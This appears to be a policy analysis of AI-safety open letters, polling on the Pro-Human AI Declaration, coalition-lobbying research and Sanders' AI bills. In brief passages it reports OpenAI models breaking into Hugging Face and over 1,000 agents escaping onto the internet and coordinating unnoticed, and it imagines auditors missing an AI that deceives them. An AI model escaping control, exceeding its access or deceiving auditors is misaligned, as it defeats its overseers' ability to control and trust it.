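A poll that accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration appears to offer direct evidence on bundling in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents read pairs of opposing statements and chose the statement they preferred in each pair. One pair presented two complete visions of AI, and others each covered a single theme.

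| Subject of the pair | Chose control and accountability | Chose speed and light rules |
|---|---|---|
| All themes together | 80% | 10% |
| Human control | 77% | 11% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% |
| Responsibility of AI companies | 72% | 15% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% |

The package did better than any of its four themes, but people could still have averaged. Averaging would not necessarily put the package near the mean of the four themes, about 73 percent, because a percentage of people doesn't measure how strongly each person feels. In the earlier example of the parent and the researcher, both readers average, yet a threshold of 6 gives the two-harm statement twice as many supporters as the narrow one.

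The opposing statements also changed from pair to pair. In the overall vision, Statement A described AI that serves people, with protection for children, strong privacy and accountable companies. Statement B combined fast progress, few heavy rules, safety mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets deciding what works, so a voter who chose it had to accept all of these at once. The single-theme alternatives were easier to like. One allowed AI tutors and coaches for people who want them, and another still held companies accountable for "real negligence and fraud". Part of Statement A's lead in the overall vision may therefore come from a less attractive alternative.

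The wording also left little room for middle positions. Someone who wanted rapid development with strict liability had no statement that matched their view, and would probably have picked A. A fairer test of bundling would keep the opposing statement the same and show separate groups either the full package or a single theme. The three-point lead over human control alone is too small to mean much, though the 11-point lead over concentration of power is harder to dismiss.

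Statement A also combines policies and values, so it is more like the climate packages than a list of dangers. Even a clear result would therefore be weak evidence about whether to name more harms.

The survey has two strengths. The Future of Life Institute weighted respondents by their performance on attention checks, including questions about fictional politicians and policies. Support also crossed party lines, with 89 percent of Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters choosing Statement A. It is reasonable to conclude that most voters prefer an AI industry with rules to one with hardly any.

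Support for particular rules is less certain. The published summary gives results for 19 principles, and between 69 and 85 percent of respondents agreed with each one. Labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives are very different policies, but 77 percent agreed with each. This suggests that many people were expressing a general attitude to AI companies rather than weighing each proposal. The principles also mentioned no costs, such as higher prices or slower medical research, which opponents of a bill would bring up.

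A prohibition on superintelligence had the lowest agreement, at 69 percent, but only 9 percent opposed it. More than a fifth of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, and an advertising campaign could still move them in either direction.

### Agreement and priority

Legislators need to know whether voters agree with a proposal and whether it will change anyone's vote. In a hypothetical district of 100 voters, 80 want stricter AI rules and 10 do not. If two of the 80 and four of the 10 would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who wants to be re-elected has a reason to side with the 10, so a proposal with eight-to-one support can fail.

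Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Asked about particular effects of AI, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. But when people ranked AI against other problems, they put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People also fear that AI will make two of those four worse, so a statement that names them might draw some of the attention they already get. It might equally remind voters of a problem they would rather have the government tackle directly.

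The gap is wider for extinction. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a US survey in which 22 percent of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI in everyday life. Many people evidently accept the claim without it affecting how they live. Because they already believe it, repeating it is unlikely to make them write to a legislator.

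Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. In data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected up to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement appeared, from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. A news story about a death differs from an open letter in more ways than the harm it describes, but Raine's case seems to have raised public interest in regulation more than either of the big letters of 2023.

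Public priorities can change quickly. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that views on AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote". But people are not always good at explaining their own votes, and someone who has just spent twenty minutes answering questions about AI is likely to overrate its importance.

Actions are better evidence than stated intentions. By the end of the Social Change Lab trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes seconds, and they had just read about AI at the researchers' request, but it takes more commitment than ticking a box marked "agree". Climate researchers went further in an experiment with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, described in LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). They showed different advertisements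 to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities to see which ones drew people to local events. An AI campaign could do the same with three advertisements, one naming extinction, one naming harm to children and one naming both, and count how many people in each group contact their representative.

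## Whether a broad alliance helps or hurts

Unions, churches and AI researchers who sign the same statement may go on to lobby for it together. Political scientists have studied whether such mixed coalitions get more from governments than coalitions of similar groups do. Nearly all of their evidence comes from lobbying on a particular bill or regulation, whereas an open letter usually appears before anyone has drafted a bill or regulation.

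### Mixed support in congressional committees

Most bills in the US Congress die in committee because the chair never puts them forward for debate and amendment. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied which kinds of support help a bill past this point, and summarised the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Lorenz used records of which organisations publicly backed or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014.

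Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented many industries, causes and other interests, a difference Lorenz calls substantial. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than smaller ones, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Lorenz explains that chairs have limited room on the agenda and want to use it for bills that can pass later. If a hospital chain, a church and a union all support a bill, legislators from many kinds of district will have constituents who want it. Chairs most need this kind of evidence that a bill can pass when the two parties share control of government, and diverse coalitions were more influential in those years.

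This pattern doesn't prove that diverse support helps bills advance, since groups may prefer to back bills that already look likely to advance. MapLight, the nonprofit that compiled the records, also concentrated on prominent bills.

Lorenz counts organisations as a coalition if they publicly took the same side on a bill, whether or not they campaigned together. People who sign a general statement have acted together but have not taken a side on any bill. The 313 organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration will be a coalition in Lorenz's sense only when many of them endorse the same bill. Until then, a committee chair can't tell whether a church that signed out of concern for children would also support audits of frontier models.

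The result for large coalitions suggests that the number of signatures is a poor way to judge a statement. An endorsement from one teachers' union would widen the range of interests behind *Pacing the Frontier* much more than another thousand signatures from AI company staff.

### Busy issues and quiet ones

Diversity can also hurt a coalition. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. On issues that got a lot of attention from lobbyists, coalitions that combined different kinds of interest, such as business associations and campaign groups, were significantly more successful at getting the policy they wanted than more uniform coalitions. They were less successful than uniform coalitions on issues that got little attention from lobbyists. Junk calls this attention salience, and it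 can differ from how much attention an issue gets from the press or the public.

Junk gives two reasons. When many groups are lobbying, policymakers worry more about the backlash against a decision that lacks broad support. Competition from other groups also gives unlikely partners a reason to settle their differences and work efficiently. When few groups are lobbying, unlikely partners still have to negotiate a joint position and risk their reputations by appearing beside an opponent, but policymakers have less reason to care how broad a coalition is.

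An AI alliance may therefore help on some issues and hurt on others. Technology companies, governors, unions and child safety groups all lobby on a federal proposal to override state AI laws, so a mixed coalition should do well there. Far fewer organisations are likely to lobby on the technical standard that auditors use to test a model for dangerous abilities. On that issue, three specialist groups with a shared draft might achieve more than an alliance that needs a church and an actors' union to approve every change.

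Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, found that coalitions had more influence over US regulations when salience was low. This is compatible with Junk's result, despite the apparent conflict, because Dwidar's result concerns how much influence coalitions have in general, while Junk's concerns how much diversity adds to that influence. The invented success rates in this table are consistent with both results.

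| | Uniform coalition | Mixed coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet issue | 50% | 45% |
| Busy issue | 25% | 40% |

Both coalitions succeed more often on the quiet issue, yet diversity helps only on the busy one.

### What agencies take from a coalition

US agencies must publish draft regulations and consider the public's comments before they issue a final version. Dwidar collected comments that several organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015, and used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that also appeared in the final rules. Shared phrases may indicate influence because commenters often recommend exact wording, which agencies may copy.

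Agencies favoured organisationally diverse coalitions, such as a company working with a civil liberties group. Bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar called the effect of organisational diversity "really striking". Dwidar thought that partners who overcome their differences pool more information and seem more credible to officials, who may have thousands of comments to read.

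A comment and a final rule may share wording because both quote the draft, so Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from about 225 comments. The new scores correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so quotation does not explain much of the overlap. An agency may also have decided on a change before it read the comment, which is harder to rule out.

The result for bipartisan coalitions is awkward for the Declaration's organisers, because reporters were most impressed that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had signed the same text. An agency official may care more that a union and an AI company agree on an audit rule than about bipartisan support. Elected politicians could well value bipartisan support more, because a supporter from their own party protects them from attack by their own side.

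*Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Joining a coalition did not by itself make these groups more influential on behalf of their most disadvantaged members, but larger coalitions, and those with diverse organisations and more money, were more influential. The evidence on money is mixed, however, because Dwidar said in the 2019 interview that coalitions with greater resources did no better.

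*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) reports that Nelson and Yackee's 2012 study of agency rules found coalitions influential when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. Open letters seldom meet both conditions. The extinction statement's signatories agreed on a position and included many experts, but the statement gave officials no technical information about any measure. The Declaration proposes many measures, but its signatories endorsed only their "spirit".

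Comments on regulations also differ from open letters because they can give an agency wording to adopt. By Dwidar's measure, the extinction statement could hardly have influenced any rule, because its 22 words include nothing a rule could copy. Campaigns that send agencies thousands of form letters are a closer parallel to the statement. *Policy Influence*, a study of such pressure campaigns, found little evidence that they directly made lobbying more successful. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when advocacy groups mobilised the public, and coalitions did better when more legislators supported them. However, legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

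These results may partly arise because groups decide whether to mobilise the public based on how likely they think they are to win. Still, organisers of an AI statement should probably take their signatures to legislators who can pressure an agency, and send the agency a technical proposal.

### How an alliance can hide bad news

Officials may take agreement between unlikely partners as a sign that a policy is good. Dodyk's mathematical model shows how this can mislead them. In the model, two groups can each pay for evidence about whether a policy works, and they can hide but not fake what they find.

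In Dodyk's illustration, a policy has a 25 percent chance of being good. A favourable study alone raises this to 60 percent, and an unfavourable study alone lowers it to 10 percent. If two independent studies disagree, the chance is 33 percent.

Suppose a legislator will adopt any policy that is more likely than not to be good. Two groups that lobby separately for different policies have to compete, which pushes each to reveal what it knows. If they form an alliance behind one policy, they can commission two studies, publish the favourable one and withhold the other. A legislator who suspects this will still put the chance that the policy is good at 51 percent and adopt it, because the withheld study may also have been favourable. The legislator cannot treat silence about a second study as proof that it was unfavourable, since studies cost money and the alliance may have paid for only one.

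The model is theoretical, and under other conditions it predicts that coalitions pool evidence and leave the policymaker better informed. But it is easy to imagine allies in AI policy being tempted to withhold evidence. If a union and a safety group both want mandatory audits, neither gains by publishing a study in which auditors failed to notice that an AI system was deceiving them. A legislator should ask each group separately what evidence it has.

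### Leicht's case against a popular movement

These studies mostly concern organised lobbies. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), discusses a larger project, a popular movement that would make politicians expect to win or lose votes over AI safety. Leicht expects such a movement to do more harm than good. The argument has three main premises:

1. Complicated arguments about loss of control and misuse will not attract a mass following, so organisers have to draw on other grievances, such as job loss, environmental damage, inequality and hostility to technology companies.
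2. These grievances will reshape the movement's demands, because safety advocates have neither a stable demand nor a visible measure of success to hold it together.
3. The movement will then promote outdated or unworkable policies and make AI a more divisive political issue.

Warnings of extinction did badly with the public in message tests in the US and Britain, which supports the premise about grievances. People who favour a broad alliance can accept this and reply that many of the grievances are about the same companies. Adam Raine had confided in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also OpenAI's. A parent who fears another suicide and a researcher who fears loss of control both have reason to want the company to test its models, let in outside auditors and report failures.

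This reply is good for some harms and poor for others, as the table shows.

| Harm | Who is best placed to prevent it | Rules that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a suicide | AI developer | Testing, audits, incident reporting, liability |
| A model escapes human control | AI developer | Testing, audits, incident reporting, limits on development |
| A terrorist designs a virus with AI | AI developer, laboratories that make DNA | Testing, audits, screening of DNA orders |
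| A company replaces its staff with AI | Employer | Bargaining rights, retraining, severance pay |
| A data centre strains the local water supply | Data centre owner, local authorities | Planning and water rules |

Child safety groups and people who fear extinction can want nearly the same law. But that law may not prevent job loss, because a perfectly safe and well-audited model might replace more workers than an unreliable one. An alliance that includes unions needs to add a separate demand for them or offer something else they value, such as a say in how employers use AI.

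Leicht's premise about demands assumes that people join movements for vague ideas and specific demands, and that many will see a change of demand as a betrayal. Yet safety advocates have to change their demands as the technology changes. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, would by now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were dying. AI safety supporters cannot see the risk of extinction fall, so they may drift towards causes where success is easier to recognise.

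Drafters can avoid part of this problem by choosing demands that last. A legal duty to admit independent auditors can stay the same while the auditors update their tests, and liability does not need a technical threshold. An alliance can also count present harms, such as serious incidents involving chatbots, although fewer incidents would not be evidence that people were less likely to lose control of AI. But Leicht's objection still applies to limits on development, because any limit has to specify which systems it covers, and the right set may change within a year.

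Leicht's example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with different motives behind one demand. Leicht uses it to show that such support is hard to transfer to another cause, but it also shows that mixed motives need not weaken a demand that everyone understands. Leicht thought that transparency and whistleblower protection were too small to inspire a movement, and that safety advocates had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU. The Future of Life Institute proposed such a goal that autumn, when it published its call to prohibit superintelligence.

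The premise about results is the hardest to assess. Leicht argues that legislators will act on a movement's demand only if its supporters would reward them for that particular policy at an election. If the supporters just want "AI regulation", legislators can satisfy them with something easier. An alliance can reduce this risk by announcing in advance which provisions a bill must contain to earn its support, but it would probably lose some members because they would have to agree on the provisions.

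A broad alliance is likely to be better at blocking a bill than at writing one, because people agree much more easily on what to stop than on what to enact. Leicht credits popular opposition with helping to defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. People could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what those state laws should contain.

The evidence on division is thin. The left-right split in the campaign group Humans First fits Leicht's argument, but Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were still due to appear at the same event six months after the Declaration.

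### Who gets the blame

Leicht also warns that a movement could damage the support and credibility that AI safety already has. Legislators care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think. If legislators learn that a wealthy funder assembled the activists, they may discount the whole movement, including people who would have complained anyway. Leicht says senior US officials already watch the links between AI safety money and policy advocacy.

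The Declaration is open to this charge, because the Future of Life Institute invited the participants and paid for the advertising. But the American Federation of Teachers had members and its own guardrails for AI in schools, and neither depended on who paid for the New Orleans meeting. The charge would be more damaging to a new protest group that depended on one funder.

Protesters' actions could also hurt safety researchers. Research on environmental campaigns suggests that radical activists can help moderate ones, as long as people can tell them apart. Leicht doubts that the public would distinguish an AI protest group from a policy institute, especially if both had the same donors. This is a good reason for expert organisations to keep their distance from groups whose tactics they cannot control, but a weaker reason to avoid signing one agreed text with a union or a church.

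Leicht instead recommends narrow organisations that each credibly represent one constituency. Leicht's example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other organisations could represent workers on labour questions or artists on copyright. If several of them supported the same bill for their own reasons, they would form the kind of diverse coalition that did well in Lorenz's study. Leicht and the alliance builders therefore disagree mainly about whether different constituencies should share an organisation and a public identity, and less about whether they should support the same law.

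### Sharing a measure or sharing a word

Partners with different motives can cooperate in two ways, and a list of signatures doesn't show which one is at work. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one of them in the 1990s as an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because ecosystems depend on those species, or because the species may yield medicines. They can all support the same law without settling which reason is best.

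Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI policy in 2021. They proposed that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about more distant ones should cooperate on selected policies that would benefit both, while keeping their separate views. The Declaration's principle on labelling AI-generated content could work this way. An actor wants labels because of fake performances, an election official because of fake speeches, and a parent because a child may think a chatbot is a person. As long as they want the same labels, they don't need to agree on which problem is worst.

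In a conflationary alliance, people share a word but mean different things by it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced the term in 2023 in an essay about consciousness. He had asked people what they meant by "consciousness", and their answers included introspection, the experience of pleasure and pain, and being awake. They could all agree that consciousness was valuable, although they valued different things. People in such an alliance have a reason to leave the word undefined, because a definition would show some of them that the alliance is defending something they don't care about.

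Different groups could easily understand "human control", the first theme of the Declaration, in different ways. To a safety researcher, it may mean that operators can shut down a system that resists. A union may want workers to have a say before an employer introduces AI, and a church may be thinking of parents' authority over what their children use. A law could satisfy any one of these groups without giving the others anything.

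A demand that looks precise can have the same problem. One example is the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Stuart Russell did not regard as a ban in the usual sense. The signatories' different reasons would not matter if they agreed on what the government should do, but they may not agree.

An ambiguous word may still help early on to attract press coverage or persuade a committee to hold a hearing, since neither requires a definition. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone has to write the bill, because the bill needs a definition.

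### A union and a safety group agree on audits

Suppose a union and a safety group focused on extinction risk sign a statement calling for independent audits of frontier AI. A year later, a legislator introduces a bill that requires the audits but includes no job protections. The safety group supports the bill and the union opposes it.

The union and the safety group may have had a conflationary alliance all along, meaning that they supported the same demand but understood it differently. The union may have expected auditors to examine whether AI systems replace or monitor workers, while the safety group wanted tests for dangerous abilities. If the bill covers only dangerous abilities, the union won't get the audit it thought it had asked for.

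But the union may also want exactly the audits in the bill and still oppose it, because it fears that legislators will lose interest in AI once they have passed something. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let *a* be the value of the audits to the union and *j* the value of job protection. If the union holds out, there is a probability *p* of one bill that contains both, and otherwise nothing passes. If the audit bill passes alone, there is a probability *q* that job protection follows later. The union should support the audit bill if

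a + qj > p(a + j)

Suppose the union values the audits at 2 and job protection at 10, with *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.1. The audit bill is then worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 to the union, and holding out is worth 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the union opposes the bill. The safety group values the audits at 10 and job protection at 0, so the bill is worth 10 to it and holding out is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and it supports the bill. The two groups disagree about the bill even though both want audits and mean the same thing by "audit".

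The safety group could repair this split by credibly promising to lobby for job protection afterwards. If the promise raised *q* to 0.2, the audit bill would be worth 4 to the union, and the union should support it. Expressing general solidarity would probably not be enough, but committing staff or money might be.

The same promise would fail if they had meant different things by "audit". The union would then place no value on tests for dangerous abilities, so even with *q* at 0.2 it would value the bill at 2 and holding out at 3. The legislator would have to change what the auditors examine, or add job protection to the bill.

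| What "audit" meant to the union | *q* | Value of the audit bill | Value of holding out | Union's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audits in the bill | 0.1 | 3 | 3.6 | Opposes |
| The audits in the bill | 0.2 | 4 | 3.6 | Supports |
| A check on effects on workers | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | Opposes |
| A check on effects on workers | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | Opposes |

The numbers are invented, and a real union would also consider what its members and allies would think. But before publishing a statement, organisers can learn most of what they need by asking the union what the auditors should examine and whether it would support a bill that contained only these audits. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute partly answered these questions in the statement it attached to the Declaration. If a union says it would oppose audits alone, the organisers can add job protection to the demand or publish without the union, either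 of which is better than first learning of its opposition when it testifies against the bill.

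## Where lawmakers have quoted the statements

US Senator Bernie Sanders has copied parts of two AI open letters into a bill, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read a third statement aloud to the European Parliament. Quotations are the easiest use of a statement to find, since legislatures publish searchable records of their bills and debates. They are also easy to overrate, because a politician can quote a warning in support of a policy that its signatories never asked for, or adopt their policy without mentioning them.

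### How to trace a statement

The following procedure works for any legislature that publishes its records:

1. Note the statement's date and exact wording, and collect the names people use for it. The Pause letter's title is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, but politicians may call it the Musk letter or the six-month pause.
2. Choose two or three short phrases that people did not use about AI before the statement appeared. Search for each one in earlier records, and drop any that turns up.
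3. Search for the title and the phrases in bills, hearings, debates, speeches and press releases. For the US Congress, floor speeches are in the Congressional Record (2026), which has one that Sanders gave on AI on 25 February, a month before the first of the bills below. Hansard does the same job for the British Parliament.
4. Search for prominent signatories, preferably near words such as "letter", "signed" or "warned".
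5. Search for the demand in other words, ignoring the statement altogether.
6. Read the whole document around each hit and grade it by level of uptake. Record the date, the speaker, the version of the text, whether the speaker agreed with the statement, and whether the speaker used its harms, its demand or its famous names.

Recording which part of a statement a politician quoted shows whether the quote came from a long list of harms, or whether a short demand would have been enough.

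### Searching the data centre bill

On 25 March 2026 Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres. The bill begins with findings, a section that gives the sponsors' reasons and imposes no duties. The section has 16 entries, of which ten are warnings about AI and six are calls for regulation or a pause.

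| Search term | What it finds in S. 4214 | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | The Pause letter's title, four questions and demand | Quotation |
| "strong public buy-in" | The prohibition from the Statement on Superintelligence, without its title | Quotation |
| "Hinton" | A personal estimate of the chance that AI wipes people out, and the prohibition again | None for the estimate; the prohibition already counts |
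| "Musk" | Four personal remarks in two entries, and the Pause letter again | None for the remarks; the letter already counts |
| "risk of extinction" | Nothing | None |
| "Pro-Human" | Nothing | None |

Sanders quotes the Statement on Superintelligence without giving its title, attributing its words to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders", so a search for titles would miss it. Searching for signatories would return more than the joint statements, because Elon Musk appears in three entries, and Hinton, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in two each, mostly for remarks they made individually. The bill also lists the personal fortunes of five billionaires next to their predictions or plans, presumably so that readers will treat these as admissions by people who stand to gain.

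The extinction statement is missing from the findings, although at least six of its signatories appear in them. The most likely reason is that it contains no demand. Sanders listed both open letters among the calls for regulation and "reasonable pauses", where the extinction statement would not have fitted. It might have fitted among the ten warnings, but six of those are about jobs, and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance already covers extinction.

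The bill gives some support to the idea that lawmakers are more likely to quote a letter that lists many harms. Sanders reproduced all four of the Pause letter's questions, including those about propaganda and jobs, and a broad letter is clearly useful to the sponsor of a broad bill. But the words quoted from the Statement on Superintelligence name no harm, and they share with the Pause letter quotation a demand to stop something.

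### What the quotations do in the bill

The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress had met a list of conditions in later laws and expressly ended the halt. Several of these conditions don't correspond to any question in the Pause letter. Under the bill, AI data centres include any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site with a peak load above 20 megawatts that can either deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

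| Concern | In the Pause letter's questions? | Condition for ending the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Yes | None |
| Job loss | Yes | Policies to prevent job displacement and share the wealth from AI |
| Nonhuman minds and loss of control | Yes | Federal approval of AI products before release, including for threats to "the future of humanity" |
| Electricity bills | No | New data centres do not raise them |
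| Climate and environment | No | New data centres do no harm to either |
| Local control, subsidies and union jobs | No | A local veto, no subsidies, and strong labour standards |

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The letter's headline demand is a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, but under the bill an AI lab could continue that training in its existing data centres. A shortage of new data centres would probably slow the lab eventually, but passing the bill would not fulfil even part of the letter's demand, so a coder should record a quotation and nothing higher.

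The bill comes closer to one of the letter's smaller measures, which was for governments to track large pools of computing power. It would have the Secretary of Energy publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre. The match is only partial, because those reports would mostly cover water, emissions, noise, wages and finance.

A coder can test whether a quotation is merely decorative by deleting it and rereading the parts of the bill that create duties. Without the Pause letter, the conditions on jobs and humanity's future would lose some of their justification. The conditions on electricity and climate would be just as well justified, and they explain why a bill about AI should stop people from constructing buildings. The quotation therefore supports some of the bill's conditions but does not explain its main measure.

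### The letter Sanders did not quote

The demand for a construction halt came from a different letter, which more than 200 advocacy groups, led by the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch, sent to House and Senate leaders in December 2025. The groups requested a national moratorium on data centres, citing electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

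The findings in S. 4214 do not mention the December letter, although the bill contains its demand. A search for quotations would therefore credit each of the AI letters with two levels of uptake and the December letter with none. Searching for the demand itself puts the December letter at the fourth level, a demand placed in a bill. The 200 groups may not deserve all the credit, since towns and counties in states such as Missouri and Georgia had been passing temporary bans since August 2025.

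Sanders may have left out the environmental groups because people expect them to oppose a building that uses a lot of electricity. A warning from the head of an AI company is more useful to a sponsor who has to persuade sceptics. If that is the reason, politicians will tend to quote the most unexpected supporters of a policy and leave out those who proposed it.

Coders should also check which version of a bill people are quoting. On the day of the announcement, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted legislative text about ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people". Those words are not in S. 4214 as Sanders introduced it. A coder who finds a borrowed phrase only in a draft or a press report should record where it appeared, because no legislator could vote on that wording.

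### Support and status

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June 2026. It had nine cosponsors, all Democrats (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Senate bill went to the committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

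The warnings about humanity's future became less prominent as the bill gained supporters. The Senate text requires that AI products not threaten "the future of humanity". Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office released *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) with a summary of the House bill, in which the equivalent passage refers to "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but her examples were surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

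Campaigners went further in the same direction. The message that Food & Water Watch's *Congress* invites people to send to their representatives mentions water, energy bills, the climate and disruption to communities, but not jobs, propaganda or loss of control. Representatives can learn much from these messages about voters' views on data centres, but nothing about their views on the Pause letter.

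When the bill appeared, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Noor thought it highly unlikely to pass the Senate while the Trump administration was promoting rapid AI growth.

The bill's prospects in the House improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. On 17 November, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members called for the bill to pass at a Food & Water Watch event outside the Capitol. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that the group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. Food & Water Watch lists Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, as a supporter of a national moratorium, although he was not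 among the original cosponsors.

Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the sponsors reintroduce them, the same quotation from the Pause letter will appear in new bills. The old and new bills should count as one use of the letter, because they would all stem from a single decision to quote it, made in March 2026.

### A narrower bill from the same senator

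In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It focuses on loss of control and leaves out electricity and climate.

| | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence, permanently; work on other advanced AI, temporarily |
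| What would end the temporary halt | Laws on safety, jobs, wealth, electricity and the environment | A new federal department with staff and clear rules |
| Criminal penalties | None in the text | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Reasons in the sponsors' documents | Mainly jobs; also surveillance, electricity and extinction | Mainly loss of control; also biological weapons |
| Open letters quoted | Two, in the findings | None in the announcement or the sponsors' summary |

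Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the temporary pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The pause would therefore stop nearly everything covered by the Pause letter, as well as some smaller models. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI.

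The data centre bill quotes the Pause letter but does not adopt its main demand. The superintelligence bill adopts something very close to that demand, although its sponsors' announcement never mentions the letter. Counting quotations alone would therefore give the wrong idea of which bill is closer to the letter.

The superintelligence bill also contains the main demand of the Statement on Superintelligence, a prohibition, but omits the statement's provision for ending it once scientists and the public are satisfied. The two differ more in their definitions. The statement is about AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly everything. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which might cover products already on sale. On the day the sponsors announced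 the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

A coder should place the statement's demand at the fourth level and note how indirect the trace is. Sen. Bernie Sanders had quoted the prohibition in March, so he knew of it. But his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the ban with recent events and the companies' own promises. It says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet in July and coordinated with each other, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous, and accuses the companies of doing nothing to back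 them up.

A broken promise or an actual incident is probably more useful to a legislator than an open letter. The legislator can cite the company that failed and what it failed to do, instead of only the signatories' opinion of what might happen.

### Who backed the ban

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The engineer said this was not the employer's view.

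The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns on the same danger but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged objections, including from the industry, to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

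Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. It also reported the view that talk of an AI apocalypse is another form of hype, and that society should focus on the technology's human-scale effects. Critics of the Pause letter made a similar argument in 2023. A bill about one danger is more open to this criticism than one that also protects jobs and guards against higher electricity costs.

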